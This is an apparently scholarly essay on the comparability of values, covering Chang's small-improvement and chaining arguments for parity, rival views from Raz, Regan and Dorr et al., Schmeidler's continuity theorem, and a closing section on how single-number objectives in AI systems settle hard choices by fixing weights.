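Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. To test whether they are equally good, we can raise the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars. If the careers had been equally good, the clarinettist's would now be better, just as adding a sock to one of two equally heavy suitcases makes it the heavier one. But the raise doesn't seem to make the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's.

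This is the *small-improvement argument*. Its general form, with the covering value held fixed, is:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who stated it in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl note in *The case for comparability* (2022) that his target was the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, which requires people, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Raz turned de Sousa's argument into one about judgements of value, and Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

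In the weights example, Mozart scores 9 for originality and 5 for skill. If we raise his originality to 9.1, his overall score is 6.64 when originality has a weight of 0.4 and 7.46 when it has a weight of 0.6, both higher than before. But Michelangelo scores 7.4 at a weight of 0.4, so the improved Mozart is still not more creative than Michelangelo.

The improvement doesn't have to be tiny. At (10, 5), Mozart would score only 7.0 at a weight of 0.4, so even an extra point of originality would not be enough. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers "huge-improvement" versions of the argument, which seem more promising in some ways. If a large improvement fails to make one option better than the other, we can hardly explain this by saying that the two were almost tied and we overlooked a slight difference.

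One objection to the second premise is that an extra $1,000 makes a legal career better as a legal career, but not as a career. The covering value would then change partway through the argument. Chang, who credits this objection to Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner, replies that we can compare two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law. If neither is the better legal career, adding $1,000 to the public interest lawyer's salary needn't make public interest law the better one.

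The second premise would also follow from *Strong Pareto*, the principle that one item is better overall than another if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on every other. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* defends this principle against recent counterexamples. Chang can't rely on it in a simple form, since she thinks more pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. But she only needs cases in which the improvement does make the item better, and slightly higher pay plausibly makes a career better.

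### Whether we just don't know

The first and third premises are more controversial. Regan objected to Raz in 1989 that we may be unable to tell how the options compare. If the law career is slightly better than the clarinettist's, we shouldn't be surprised that ten dollars doesn't reverse the order. We would be mistaking our uncertainty for knowledge that neither career is better.

Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and full-bodied, and a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant. Neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. You are normally the authority on which drink tastes better to you. A sceptic would have to say that one of them does taste better to you, or that they taste equally good,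 but that you can't find out which of these is true.

Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that you might still be wrong, because your memory of the coffee fades while you drink the tea. Chang replies with an example of two dresses, one blue and one red, that are both in front of you while you decide which you like better. She admits that we can be wrong about our tastes when a difference is too small to notice, such as one more grain of sugar, but coffee and tea taste obviously different.

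This is a strong example, though a sceptic could accept it and still maintain that one of the three relations always holds between careers or ways of distributing wealth, where nobody has the same authority. Chang points out that even this concession would give her some items for which trichotomy fails. The coffee and tea also suit the chaining argument, as they must, because the two arguments support parity only if they apply to the same pair. Jasmine tea so weak and stale that it barely tastes of anything is clearly worse than the coffee, and we could improve it in small steps until it became the good cup of tea.

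Chang also wants to extend the argument to cases without this authority. She returns to the committee that studied Aye's and Bea's writings and concluded that neither is more talented. In her view, the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one of them is more talented. If people regularly reach such conclusions after careful study, anyone who thinks the conclusions are always wrong needs to explain the mistake.

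However, a committee could easily confuse the claim that Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo with the claim that he was neither *clearly* more nor *clearly* less creative. A reader who commented on *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post that sets out a formal model of Chang's premises, found the second claim far more plausible. After long study, a committee might reason that any real difference in talent would have shown up by now, which is often true but not always. The coffee and tea example is therefore better evidence than the committee's judgment.

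### The version with fifty-cent steps

Chang has another version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Someone who knows nothing about two careers could still accept that one extra dollar of salary can't turn a career from *worse* than a very different career into *better* than it. Suppose this is true of a career in law and a career in philosophy. The argument then goes as follows:

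1. With a low enough salary the law career is worse than the philosophy career, and with a high enough salary it is better.
2. If we raise the salary one dollar at a time, no single dollar takes the law career from worse to better. So at some salary, say $80,000, it is neither worse nor better.
3. Suppose that at $80,000 the two careers are equally good.
4. Then the law career is worse than the philosophy career at $79,999.50 and better at $80,000.50.
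5. But these salaries differ by only a dollar, so one dollar would take the law career from worse to better after all.
6. So the careers are not equally good at $80,000, and none of the three usual relations holds.

The fifty cents matter because, if we looked only at whole dollars, the law career could be worse at $79,999, equally good at $80,000 and better at $80,001. No single one-dollar raise would then take it from worse to better.

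Regan can reject the claim about a dollar. If one of the three relations always holds and more money always makes a career better, there is an exact point at which the law career overtakes the philosophy career, and some one-dollar raise crosses it. The weights example behaves this way if 0.5 is the only admissible weight. A sculptor with 5 for originality and 8.95 for skill is then less creative than Mozart, and one with the same originality and 9.05 for skill is more creative. It is hard to believe that creativity or careers have such an exact point, but the idea isn't incoherent, and Regan can add that the point may exist even if nobody could find it.

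### Two claims about small changes

The fifty-cent argument and the chaining argument use similar claims, and Chang describes the second as relying on a "related intuition". But the two claims are not equally strong:

- **Fifty-cent argument:** a small change can't turn an item from worse than a very different item into better than it.
- **Chaining argument:** a small change can't turn two very different items from comparable into incomparable.

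The claim about worse and better allows a small change to make a career no longer worse, as long as the same change doesn't make it better. Many small changes can therefore take a career from worse to better, which everyone agrees is possible. Chang points out that repeating the claim doesn't produce a sorites paradox, although vagueness might still affect the careers in the middle. The claim about comparability, by contrast, applies at every step, so it implies that comparability holds along the whole chain.

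The weights example shows how much more the chaining argument requires us to accept. Mozart is better than a sculptor with 5 for originality as long as the sculptor's skill is 7.6 or less. In steps of 0.1, the sculptor first becomes better than Mozart at 11.1, so going directly from worse to better would mean skipping thirty-four intermediate sculptors. An incomparabilist thinks that comparability ends in the single step from 7.6 to 7.7. It is therefore consistent, and not obviously arbitrary, to accept that one small step can't take a sculptor from worse than Mozart to better, while holding that one small step can end comparability.

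If both claims are true, then somewhere in the middle of the chain the two items are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang holds that such items are on a par.

### Three ways to resolve the conflict

For Mozart and Michelangelo, the two arguments support the first two of the following claims, and the third is the Trichotomy Thesis:

- Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity.
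- Neither was more creative, and they were not equally creative.
- Comparable items are always related as better, worse or equally good.

These can't all be true, and Chang, Raz and Regan each reject a different one. (Those who blame vagueness say that the second is not definitely true.)

| | Rejects | Concludes | Has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang | The Trichotomy Thesis | The two are on a par | What the fourth relation is |
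| Raz | Comparability | The two are incomparable | How a small step can end comparability |
| Regan | The failure of the three relations | One of the three relations holds | Why careful people so often judge otherwise |

The best case for Chang's answer is that it keeps what seems right in the other answers. Regan is right that the two artists are comparable, and Raz is right that none of the three usual relations holds. They disagree only because they both accept the Trichotomy Thesis, which has less independent support than either observation. In her doctoral thesis, Chang went further and argued that there is no incomparability among bearers of value. Her 2002 article is more cautious and allows for incomparability where we can't balance the relevant respects against each other.

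Raz's answer fits well with a common explanation of why trichotomy fails, which Dorr and colleagues call the *tradeoff argument*. They collect several examples. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes imagined three scientific generalisations, one supported by more experiments, one by experiments under more varied conditions, and one wider in scope. He thought there was no answer to which was most probable on the evidence. Hans Kamp made a similar point about Smith, who is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. The word "clever" doesn't determine how to weigh these abilities, so it may be true neither that Smith is cleverer nor that Jones is.

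If nothing determines how to weigh the respects, it is natural to conclude that Smith is better in one respect and Jones in another, and that there is nothing to add about who is cleverer overall. On this view, we don't need parity as an extra relation. Boot, in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, also thinks that the burden of proof is on Chang, because she wants to replace a widely accepted thesis with a new and counterintuitive one. The main drawback of Raz's answer is that he has to reject the difference principle, but the principle has enough problems of its own that rejecting it may be reasonable.

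Regan's answer gives a total order, provided that "at least as good as" is transitive. According to Dorr and colleagues, he argues from the requirements of practical reason that one of the three relations always holds for "good" in G. E. Moore's sense. If Chang is right that justified choice requires comparability, and Raz is right that there are only three ways to compare, then we can justify a choice only where one of the three relations holds. That doesn't prove that one always does, but it makes Regan's approach attractive to people who think reason can guide hard choices, and gives them a motive for suspecting the small-improvement argument.

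Justin Klocksiem also defends the Trichotomy Thesis, arguing that a version of the main argument against it is unsound. The most general defence comes from the logic of comparative words.

### An argument from the logic of "better"

Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can be assessed in a given respect, either one is better than the other in that respect or they are equally good. They call this principle *Comparability*. Their sense of the word is narrower than Chang's, so they class her as a believer in incomparability.

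Their first argument is about inferences that almost everyone accepts:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
- Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good.

If the three relations can all fail to hold, both inferences are invalid, because each could have a true premise and a false conclusion. We don't usually reason this way about relations that can fail in both directions. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

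Opponents could say that "as good as" presupposes that the two items are comparable in the narrow sense, just as "Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage" presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. The inferences would then be safe whenever we were entitled to make them. Dorr and colleagues test this proposal with the sentence "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's". If the proposal were right, we could object to this sentence by asking why the speaker assumes that either paper is at least as good as the other. That would be a bizarre question, even if one paper is better written and the other more accurate. The proposal would also mean that anyone who states the premises of the small-improvement argument presupposes that its conclusion is false.

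The other main argument uses a chain, this time against both Chang and Raz. It relies on *Strong Monotonicity*, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. The same should be true of "very good", "very creative" and so on.

Suppose that the improved Mozart, at (9.1, 5), is very creative, while the original Mozart, at (9, 5), is not quite very creative. According to the small-improvement argument, none of the three relations holds between Michelangelo and either Mozart. But if Michelangelo is very creative, he must be more creative than the original Mozart. If he isn't, the improved Mozart must be more creative than Michelangelo. Either way, one of the relations holds, which contradicts the small-improvement argument.

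If the line between very creative and not very creative doesn't fall between these two Mozarts, it falls somewhere else. Imagine a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying ten dollars more than the last. If the small-improvement argument is right, for any two neighbours in the series there is presumably some law career that is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as either of them. At some point in the series, the careers become good, and the same reasoning applies to the two neighbours on either side of that point. So opponents of Comparability must accept that every career in the series is good or that none is, unless they reject Strong Monotonicity or think the small-improvement argument fails at that point.

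Dorr and colleagues argue that an exception there is implausible. The two clarinettists differ by ten dollars, like any other neighbours in the chain, and some law careers will have the same mix of advantages and disadvantages compared with them. We would also need exceptions for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". Since we can draw the line for "very good" in many places, we could end up with exceptions almost everywhere.

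It seems better to reject Strong Monotonicity. The weights example suggests how it could fail. Suppose an artist counts as very creative if he scores at least 6.62 at every admissible weight. The improved Mozart qualifies because his lowest score is 6.64, while Michelangelo's lowest score of 6.6 falls short. But Michelangelo still scores well above the improved Mozart at a weight of 0.4, so the improved Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo.

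This shows that one can coherently reject the principle, but Dorr and colleagues would ask why it sounds so obviously valid. We can't explain this just by saying that it works in most cases. Most foods are not pecan pies, but nobody is tempted to think "this is food, so it isn't a pecan pie" is a valid inference. Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend the possibility of incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity.

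An exception that Dorr and colleagues make also limits the linguistic argument. If Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues deny that this is a counterexample to Comparability, because they think "more edifying and entertaining" joins two separate comparisons and so is not a genuine comparative. But Chang allows a covering value to be just a list of relevant considerations. If "goodness as a career" just means salary, interest, colleagues and free time, it may be more like "edifying and entertaining" than like "tall". The logic of comparative words would then not guarantee that, of two careers, one is at least as good as the other. That logic would still apply to "more creative", if that is a single comparative, so the exception helps Chang and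 Raz more with careers than with Mozart and Michelangelo.

Dorr and colleagues think that apparent failures of Comparability are borderline cases of vague words. So, unlike Regan, they don't have to say that one of the three relations definitely holds and we don't know which. In a companion paper, they use Comparability to reach further controversial conclusions about preference and choice. They acknowledge that someone who finds those conclusions unacceptable could reject Comparability instead.

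### What parity adds

Readers who accept both of Chang's arguments may still wonder what the arguments establish. She holds that when two items are on a par, there is an evaluative difference between them that favours neither. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, doubts that this makes sense. Chang compares such a difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles by air, not 345 *northerly* miles. She also mentions the difference in length between two novels, which we can give without saying which is longer.

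Carlson objects that one of the novels *is* longer, so this difference does have a direction, even if we choose not to mention it. The distance between two cities has no direction, but it is not a difference in how much of something each city has. London can be further south than Glasgow, but neither city can have more distance than the other. Chang needs a difference in value that has no direction but is still a difference between how the two items score, and neither of her comparisons provides one.

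She could say that the difference is in quality, not quantity. Carlson replies that if we can compare amounts of value only between items of the same quality, a difference in quality looks like a reason to call the items *incomparable*.

He proposes to define parity using only "better than". In simplified form, two items are on a par if neither is better and some third item is either better than one and *almost* better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other. An item is almost better than another if it isn't better but, for example, everything better than it is also better than the other.

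In the weights example, an artist at (6.2, 9.2) is such a third item. This artist is better than Michelangelo, at (5, 9), in both respects, and scores higher than Mozart at every admissible weight except 0.6, where they tie at 7.4. So the artist isn't better than Mozart, but anyone better than the artist must also be better than Mozart. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore on a par by Carlson's definition.

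The definition also gives the result Chang wants for the Pareto rule. Take the states (10, 9) and (9, 10), where the numbers are your well-being and mine. A state that is better than the first but not better than the second must leave me at 9. If well-being has no upper limit, we can keep raising yours without ever producing a state better than the second, so no such state is almost better than it. The same problem arises for states worse than one of the two. The original two states are therefore not on a par and can count as incomparable.

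But an incomparabilist can accept all of this and still deny that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Carlson's definition identifies the pairs Chang has in mind. To show that those pairs are comparable, he uses a strengthened form of the chaining argument. The artist at (6.2, 9.2) would become better than Mozart with the slightest improvement in *either* respect, which makes it somewhat harder to believe that the two are incomparable. Carlson thinks this helps, but he allows that a committed defender of the Trichotomy Thesis will refuse to take the step. He also warns that the whole case for parity may be much weaker if the chaining argument is invalid.

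Joshua Gert has suggested explaining parity through preferences, and Rabinowicz takes up this proposal in *Modeling Parity and Incomparability*. In the version that Dorr and colleagues discuss, one item is better than another if we are *required* to prefer it, and two items are equally good if we are required to be indifferent. If neither attitude is required, neither item is better and they are not equally good. This clearly explains what people may do in hard cases, but it may not identify a single fourth relation. Carlson notes that Rabinowicz uses this approach to distinguish fourteen mutually incompatible relations, not counting incomparability, and that Chang gives little support for her claim that there are exactly four.

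Boot argues that parity makes no practical difference even if it exists. Suppose you must choose between a well-paid career and a more pleasant one. If they are on a par, you may choose either, because you know that each is better in one respect and that neither is worse overall. You would know the same things if they were incomparable, so Boot can't see why the same choice for the same reasons would be rationally permissible in one case and not in the other.

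On both views, a series of permissible choices can also end in a loss, as when the person in Chang's example turns down a banking job with a bonus and later takes it without the bonus. According to Boot, Chang accepts that this can happen with incomparable options too. She distinguishes cases in which reason permits each choice from cases in which reason gives no answer, but Boot doubts that the distinction matters, since the loss is the same and we need to avoid it just as much.

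Chang's reply depends on her view that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. On this view, a choice between two careers can be justified if they are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. In 2002 she admitted that she had not yet explained how we could justify choosing between items on a par. She later suggested to Boot that when options are on a par, we can create reasons for ourselves by an act of will, and so help to determine who we are. Boot answers that this is no different from what Raz says about choosing between incomparable options. Raz also denies that such choices are insignificant or that we should be indifferent to them.

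Boot seems to be right about which options we may choose, since neither option is worse than the other under either parity or incomparability. Chang can still say that being permitted to choose an option differs from being justified in choosing it, and that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. But she then needs to explain why an act of will can create reasons when options are on a par but not when they are incomparable. Otherwise, only people who already think that justified choice requires comparability will accept that parity brings hard choices within the scope of practical reason.

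## When continuity forces a complete ranking

Chang and Raz agree that none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between Mozart and Michelangelo. The economist David Schmeidler proved a theorem in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (1971) which implies that Chang and Raz must reject the common assumption in economics that rankings are continuous. Like the chaining argument, his proof starts with one easy comparison and extends it to hard cases. But it shows that the ranking is complete, which rules out parity.

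Nobody seems to have compared the two arguments in print. The closest link may be the reference list of *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), which includes both Chang's work on parity and an unpublished chapter by Ralf Bader, "From continuity to completeness".

Two items are *ranked* if one is better than the other or they are equally good. Items on a par are comparable in Chang's sense but unranked. Economists call a ranking *complete* if it ranks every pair, so a transitive and complete ranking is a total order.

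### Open, closed and connected

The theorem requires a notion of which items are close to each other. In the weights example, two artists are close if they have nearly the same originality and nearly the same skill. A set of artists is *open* if, for each member, every artist close enough to that member is also in the set. A set is *closed* if it contains every artist that its members come arbitrarily close to.

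If we hold sculptors' originality at 5 and vary only their skill, those with skill below 7 form an open set, because a sculptor at 6.99 can still gain a little without reaching 7. The set isn't closed, because its members come as close as we like to 7 but don't include the sculptor at 7. Adding him makes the set closed but no longer open, since any improvement would take him out of it.

The whole space and the empty set are always both open and closed. A space is *connected* if no other set in it is both, which means that we can't divide it into two separate open pieces. The line of skills from 0 to 10 is connected. If nobody could have a skill of exactly 7, the line would split into two pieces, one below 7 and one above.

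### The theorem and its proof

Suppose we have a transitive ranking of the items in a connected space, on which every item is at least as good as itself. Schmeidler's theorem has three further conditions:

- At least one item is better than another.
- *Closedness:* for any given item, the items at least as good as it form a closed set, and so do the items at most as good as it.
- *Openness:* for any given item, the items better than it form an open set, and so do the items worse than it.

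If all of these hold, the ranking is a total order.

The requirement that some item be better than another serves the same purpose as Chang's easy comparison. Without it, a ranking could leave every pair of different artists unranked and still satisfy the other conditions.

Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate the parts of Schmeidler's proof that concern the ranking from those that concern the space. The proof begins by showing that if *x* is better than *y*, then every item *z* is either better than *y* or worse than *x*. Consider two sets:

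- A contains every *z* that is better than *y* or worse than *x*.
- B contains every *z* that is at least as good as *y* or at most as good as *x*.

A is open, B is closed, and they are the same set. B contains everything in A, and could add only items exactly as good as *y* or exactly as good as *x*. But an item as good as *y* is worse than *x*, and an item as good as *x* is better than *y*, so A already contains both kinds. The set is therefore both open and closed. It isn't empty, because it contains *x*, so in a connected space it must contain everything.

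Suppose that two items, *v* and *w*, are unranked. We have shown that *v* is better than *y* or worse than *x*. Suppose that it is better than *y*. Then, by the same result applied to *v* and *y*, *w* is better than *y* or worse than *v*. It can't be worse than *v*, because the two are unranked, so *w* is better than *y* too.

Next, take the set of all items that are worse than both *v* and *w*. This set is open. It is also the set of items that are at most as good as both, because an item exactly as good as *v* and at most as good as *w* would make *v* at most as good as *w*, and the two would then be ranked. So the set is closed as well. It contains *y*, so it must contain everything, including *v*. But *v* can't be worse than itself, so no two items can be unranked. (If *v* is worse than *x* instead, the same reasoning works with the items better than both *v* and *w*.)

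### When composers and sculptors form separate groups

The theorem applies only to connected spaces, and composers and sculptors may not form one. Perhaps nobody could change gradually from a composer into a sculptor. If so, we could rank all composers against each other and all sculptors against each other, leave every composer unranked with every sculptor, and still satisfy closedness and openness. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, prove that the theorem fails on every space that is not connected, because some continuous and transitive relation on that space ranks one item above another without being complete.

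But this doesn't help someone who agrees that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi. Khan and Uyanık also prove a result for spaces made up of several connected pieces. If each piece contains an item that is better than another, and if for any two pieces at least one item in the first can be compared with one in the second, then a continuous and transitive ranking is complete. One easy comparison between a composer and a sculptor is therefore enough to make every composer comparable with every sculptor.

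We can see why by applying the last part of Schmeidler's proof to the sculptors alone. Suppose the sculptors form a continuous path from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and Mozart and Michelangelo are unranked. The set of sculptors worse than both men is open and closed, and it includes Talentlessi. It must then include every sculptor on the path, so Michelangelo would have to be worse than himself.

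This argument closely resembles Chang's. It uses the same three artists and the same gradual improvement, but replaces the difference principle with closedness, openness and transitivity. Regan would welcome its conclusion, but Chang would not, because it implies that Mozart was either more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative.

Chang can't avoid this by counting parity as a way of being ranked, because the relation "better than or on a par with" isn't transitive. For example, Mozart is on a par with Michelangelo, who is on a par with a slightly improved Mozart, but the original Mozart is worse than the improved one.

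### How the weights example escapes

The weights example has unranked pairs on a connected space, so it must violate one of the conditions. It does so at the sculptor with 5 for originality and 7⅔ for skill. When originality has a weight of 0.4, he scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7⅔ = 6.6, the same as Mozart. Mozart is ahead at every other admissible weight.

Whether Mozart counts as more creative than this sculptor depends on how we treat the tie. We could require him to score higher at *every* admissible weight, as the example did originally. Or we could allow ties, and require only that he never score lower and sometimes score higher. (Economists call a ranking a *multi-utility* ranking if, like this second one, it puts one item at least as high as another exactly when every one of several scores does.) Each rule satisfies one of Schmeidler's conditions and violates the other:

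| Rule for "more creative" | Mozart and (5, 7⅔) | Closedness | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher at every weight | Unranked | Fails | Holds |
| Never lower, and higher at some weight | Mozart is better | Holds | Fails |

On the stricter rule, Mozart is better than the sculptors with skills of 7.6, 7.66, 7.666 and so on. Their skills come as close as we like to 7⅔, but Mozart is not at least as good as the sculptor at 7⅔, so closedness fails. If we allow ties, Mozart is better than the sculptor at 7⅔, but any increase in that sculptor's skill, however small, leaves the two unranked, so the set of artists worse than Mozart isn't open.

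If 0.5 were the only admissible weight, both conditions would hold, and Mozart's lead would end in a tie.

The two conditions require this in general. Suppose a sculptor starts out worse than Mozart, improves continuously, and eventually reaches the point where he stops being worse. By closedness, Mozart is still at least as good as the sculptor at that point. If Mozart were still better, then by openness the sculptor could improve slightly more and still be worse, so he would not yet have reached that point. Mozart's superiority can therefore end only at a point where the two are equally good.

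### Gradual changes in probability

Even if we can't gradually turn a legal career into one in hang gliding, we can gradually change someone's *chance* of having one rather than the other. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves a version of Schmeidler's theorem for lotteries over a finite number of prizes. He assumes *independence*, which means that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when this remains true after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. He then considers two continuity conditions:

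- *Mixture continuity:* the proportions at which a mixture of two lotteries is at least as good as some fixed lottery form a closed set.
- *The Archimedean condition:* if one lottery is better than another, it is still better after we mix in a small enough chance of any third lottery.

Dubra shows that if a transitive ranking satisfies independence and puts at least one lottery above another, then any two of mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition and completeness imply the third. Independence turns mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition into closedness and openness, respectively, so he can apply Schmeidler's theorem.

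Suppose a patron can either commission Michelangelo for certain or take a gamble between Mozart and Talentlessi. Let the gamble's score at each weight be the average of Mozart's and Talentlessi's scores, in proportion to their chances. With an 87.5 per cent chance of Mozart, the gamble scores 5.9 at a weight of 0.4, against Michelangelo's 7.4. At a weight of 0.6, both score 6.6. With any lower chance of Mozart, the gamble is worse than Michelangelo, and with any higher chance the two are unranked. As with the sculptors, when the chance of Mozart rises, the gamble stops being worse without ever being equally good, so one of the continuity conditions must fail.

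*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola 2017) extends Dubra's result to possibly infinite-dimensional spaces. It also proves that, under a similar independence condition, mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition together imply that if A is ranked against B, and B against C, then A is ranked against C. Chang deliberately avoided assuming this. If we accept both continuity conditions for gambles, we can go directly from Mozart to Talentlessi to Michelangelo, without the sculptors in between.

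These results matter for decision theory because the usual axioms of expected utility theory include both continuity and completeness. Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of these axioms, in a passage that Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) quote in *Consequences of comparability*. But dropping completeness alone doesn't weaken the theory. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) proves that the two continuity conditions and a weak form of transitivity imply both completeness and full transitivity.

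### Whether continuity is easier to accept than the difference principle

*Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) describes Schmeidler's continuity conditions as "seemingly innocuous", and Khan and Uyanık report that many economists still regard continuity as a technical assumption with no content of its own. Part of the reason is that no finite number of observations could show it to be false, but none could show it to be true either, so we have to ask whether it is plausible in itself. Schmeidler warned in his note that conditions like these can have very restrictive consequences.

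Openness on its own is plausible. If Mozart is better than some sculptor, he should still be better after a small enough improvement in the sculptor. Openness also avoids a weakness of the difference principle, which assumes that steps of some fixed size are harmless. If being better requires scoring higher at every weight, Mozart stays better than the sculptor at (5, 7.6) only if the sculptor gains less than about 0.067 in skill, and the permitted gain shrinks as the sculptor gets closer to the limit. We therefore can't repeat a step of 0.1 all the way to Michelangelo, so openness doesn't lead to a sorites.

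But openness alone doesn't make a ranking complete. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), Schmeidler relied on this in a 1969 paper on markets where consumers' preferences could be incomplete. He assumed openness but not full continuity, which would have made the preferences complete.

Closedness also seems reasonable on its own, but we should doubt its combination with openness, which implies that "better" can turn into "not better" only at an exact tie. Chang has a separate reason to reject that implication, because her fifty-cent argument rules out an exact tie between a career in law and one in philosophy. People who find the small-improvement argument convincing should therefore find the combination less plausible than the difference principle.

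People who reject the small-improvement argument can easily accept continuity. Regan can already allow for an exact tie. Broome can accept continuity at least in the weights example, where each weight gives a continuous total order and he can say that it is indeterminate which order is correct. This is a modest advantage for both views, since neither has to explain why one of two plausible conditions fails. Chang and Raz do have to explain this, though they can reply that they have independent reasons to think the three relations fail.

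We can also state the difference principle without fixed steps. It would then imply that if a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, so are all sculptors close enough to that sculptor, and that if a sculptor is incomparable with Mozart, so are all sculptors close enough to that one. The comparable sculptors would form a set that is both open and closed, so if any sculptor on the path were comparable with Mozart, all of them would be. This gives Chang's conclusion without ruling out parity, because "comparable" is used in its wider sense, which includes parity.

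Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan used topological ideas to construct a sorites paradox. *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (Dean and Sanders 2025) shows that a continuous version depends on the existence of least upper bounds. In the weights example, 7⅔ is the least upper bound of the skills at which Mozart is better. *Deconstructing a topological sorites* (Rizza 2013) suggests that Weber and Colyvan's argument may instead support the view that sorites paradoxes can't arise in a cohesive space.

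In a connected space, any property that some items have and others lack must have a boundary, where items with the property and items without it lie as close together as we like. It is therefore unsurprising that a tiny change can make a difference somewhere. An incomparabilist can say the same about comparability, so removing the fixed steps doesn't make the difference principle any easier to defend.

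The incomparabilist might also question what "close" means. Giarlotta and Watson point out that we can derive a notion of closeness from the ranking itself, by declaring the sets in the openness condition open and those in the closedness condition closed. Schmeidler's theorem then implies that every incomplete ranking with at least one strict comparison divides its own space into separate pieces. In the weights example, the artists worse than both Mozart and Michelangelo would form a separate piece. An incomparabilist could say that a sculptor who leaves this group has changed greatly in value, even if he has gained very little skill. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the ranking is incomplete, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

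Rejecting continuity also doesn't show that a ranking is incomplete, since some arguments for completeness don't rely on continuity. For instance, Dorr and colleagues appeal to the logic of comparative words, and *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses principles about lotteries and small improvements.

An incomplete ranking can still fit a continuous numerical scale. Economists call a scale a *Richter–Peleg representation* if it gives better items higher numbers and equally good items the same number. In the weights example, an artist's score at a weight of 0.5 is such a scale, and it changes smoothly with originality and skill. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) cites several sufficient conditions for a continuous scale of this kind but leaves the general question to future work. The score alone doesn't show which artists are unranked.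 Mozart and Michelangelo both score 7, although they are not equally creative.

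## Whether these chains favour a total order for an AI system's objective

Engineers often give an AI system a number to maximise as its objective. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, a system tries out actions and learns to take those that earn the most *reward*, a number its designers attach to the results. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) discusses the computer scientist Rich Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such a number. If each outcome gets a single number, then for any two outcomes, either one has a higher number or they tie, so the objective is a total order.

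The chaining argument might seem to support giving an AI system an objective that totally orders its options, since the argument is meant to show that very different goods are comparable. But nobody seems to have applied it to AI. Goodman, like others who write about AI and hard choices, relies on the small-improvement argument and on parity, so we have to infer what the chain of sculptors implies about an AI system's objective.

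### How a single number settles a hard case

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) gives two examples of systems that turn several aims into one number. A self-driving car gives each possible path a total penalty, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and so on, and takes the path with the lowest total. A rule for allocating donated livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital.

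Once someone has set the penalty, the rule can rank any two patients. But setting the penalty means deciding how much equal access across regions is worth in lives. The researchers who simulated hundreds of these rules left that decision to policymakers. So a total order still requires the hard choice, but moves it to whoever sets the weights.

The same thing happens in the weights example. Suppose an AI system has to award a commission to the more creative artist, and its choice is between Michelangelo and either Mozart or a slightly improved Mozart with 9.1 for originality:

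| Weight on originality | Mozart | Improved Mozart | Michelangelo | Who gets the commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6.60 | 6.64 | 7.40 | Michelangelo beats either Mozart |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.05 | 7.00 | Mozart ties with Michelangelo, and the improved Mozart wins |
| 0.6 | 7.40 | 7.46 | 6.60 | Either Mozart beats Michelangelo |
| Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.60 to 7.40 | 6.64 to 7.46 | 6.60 to 7.40 | Undecided in both cases |

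At a weight of 0.5, any small improvement to either artist decides the award. A small change to the weight also decides it, since Michelangelo wins at 0.49 and Mozart at 0.51. If a system makes thousands of similar awards, an engineer's tiny adjustment to the weight could switch all of them from one kind of artist to the other. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Chang in an Oxford student newspaper, raises a similar worry that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and that acting on the distortion at scale leads to misalignment, a mismatch between what AI systems do and what people value.

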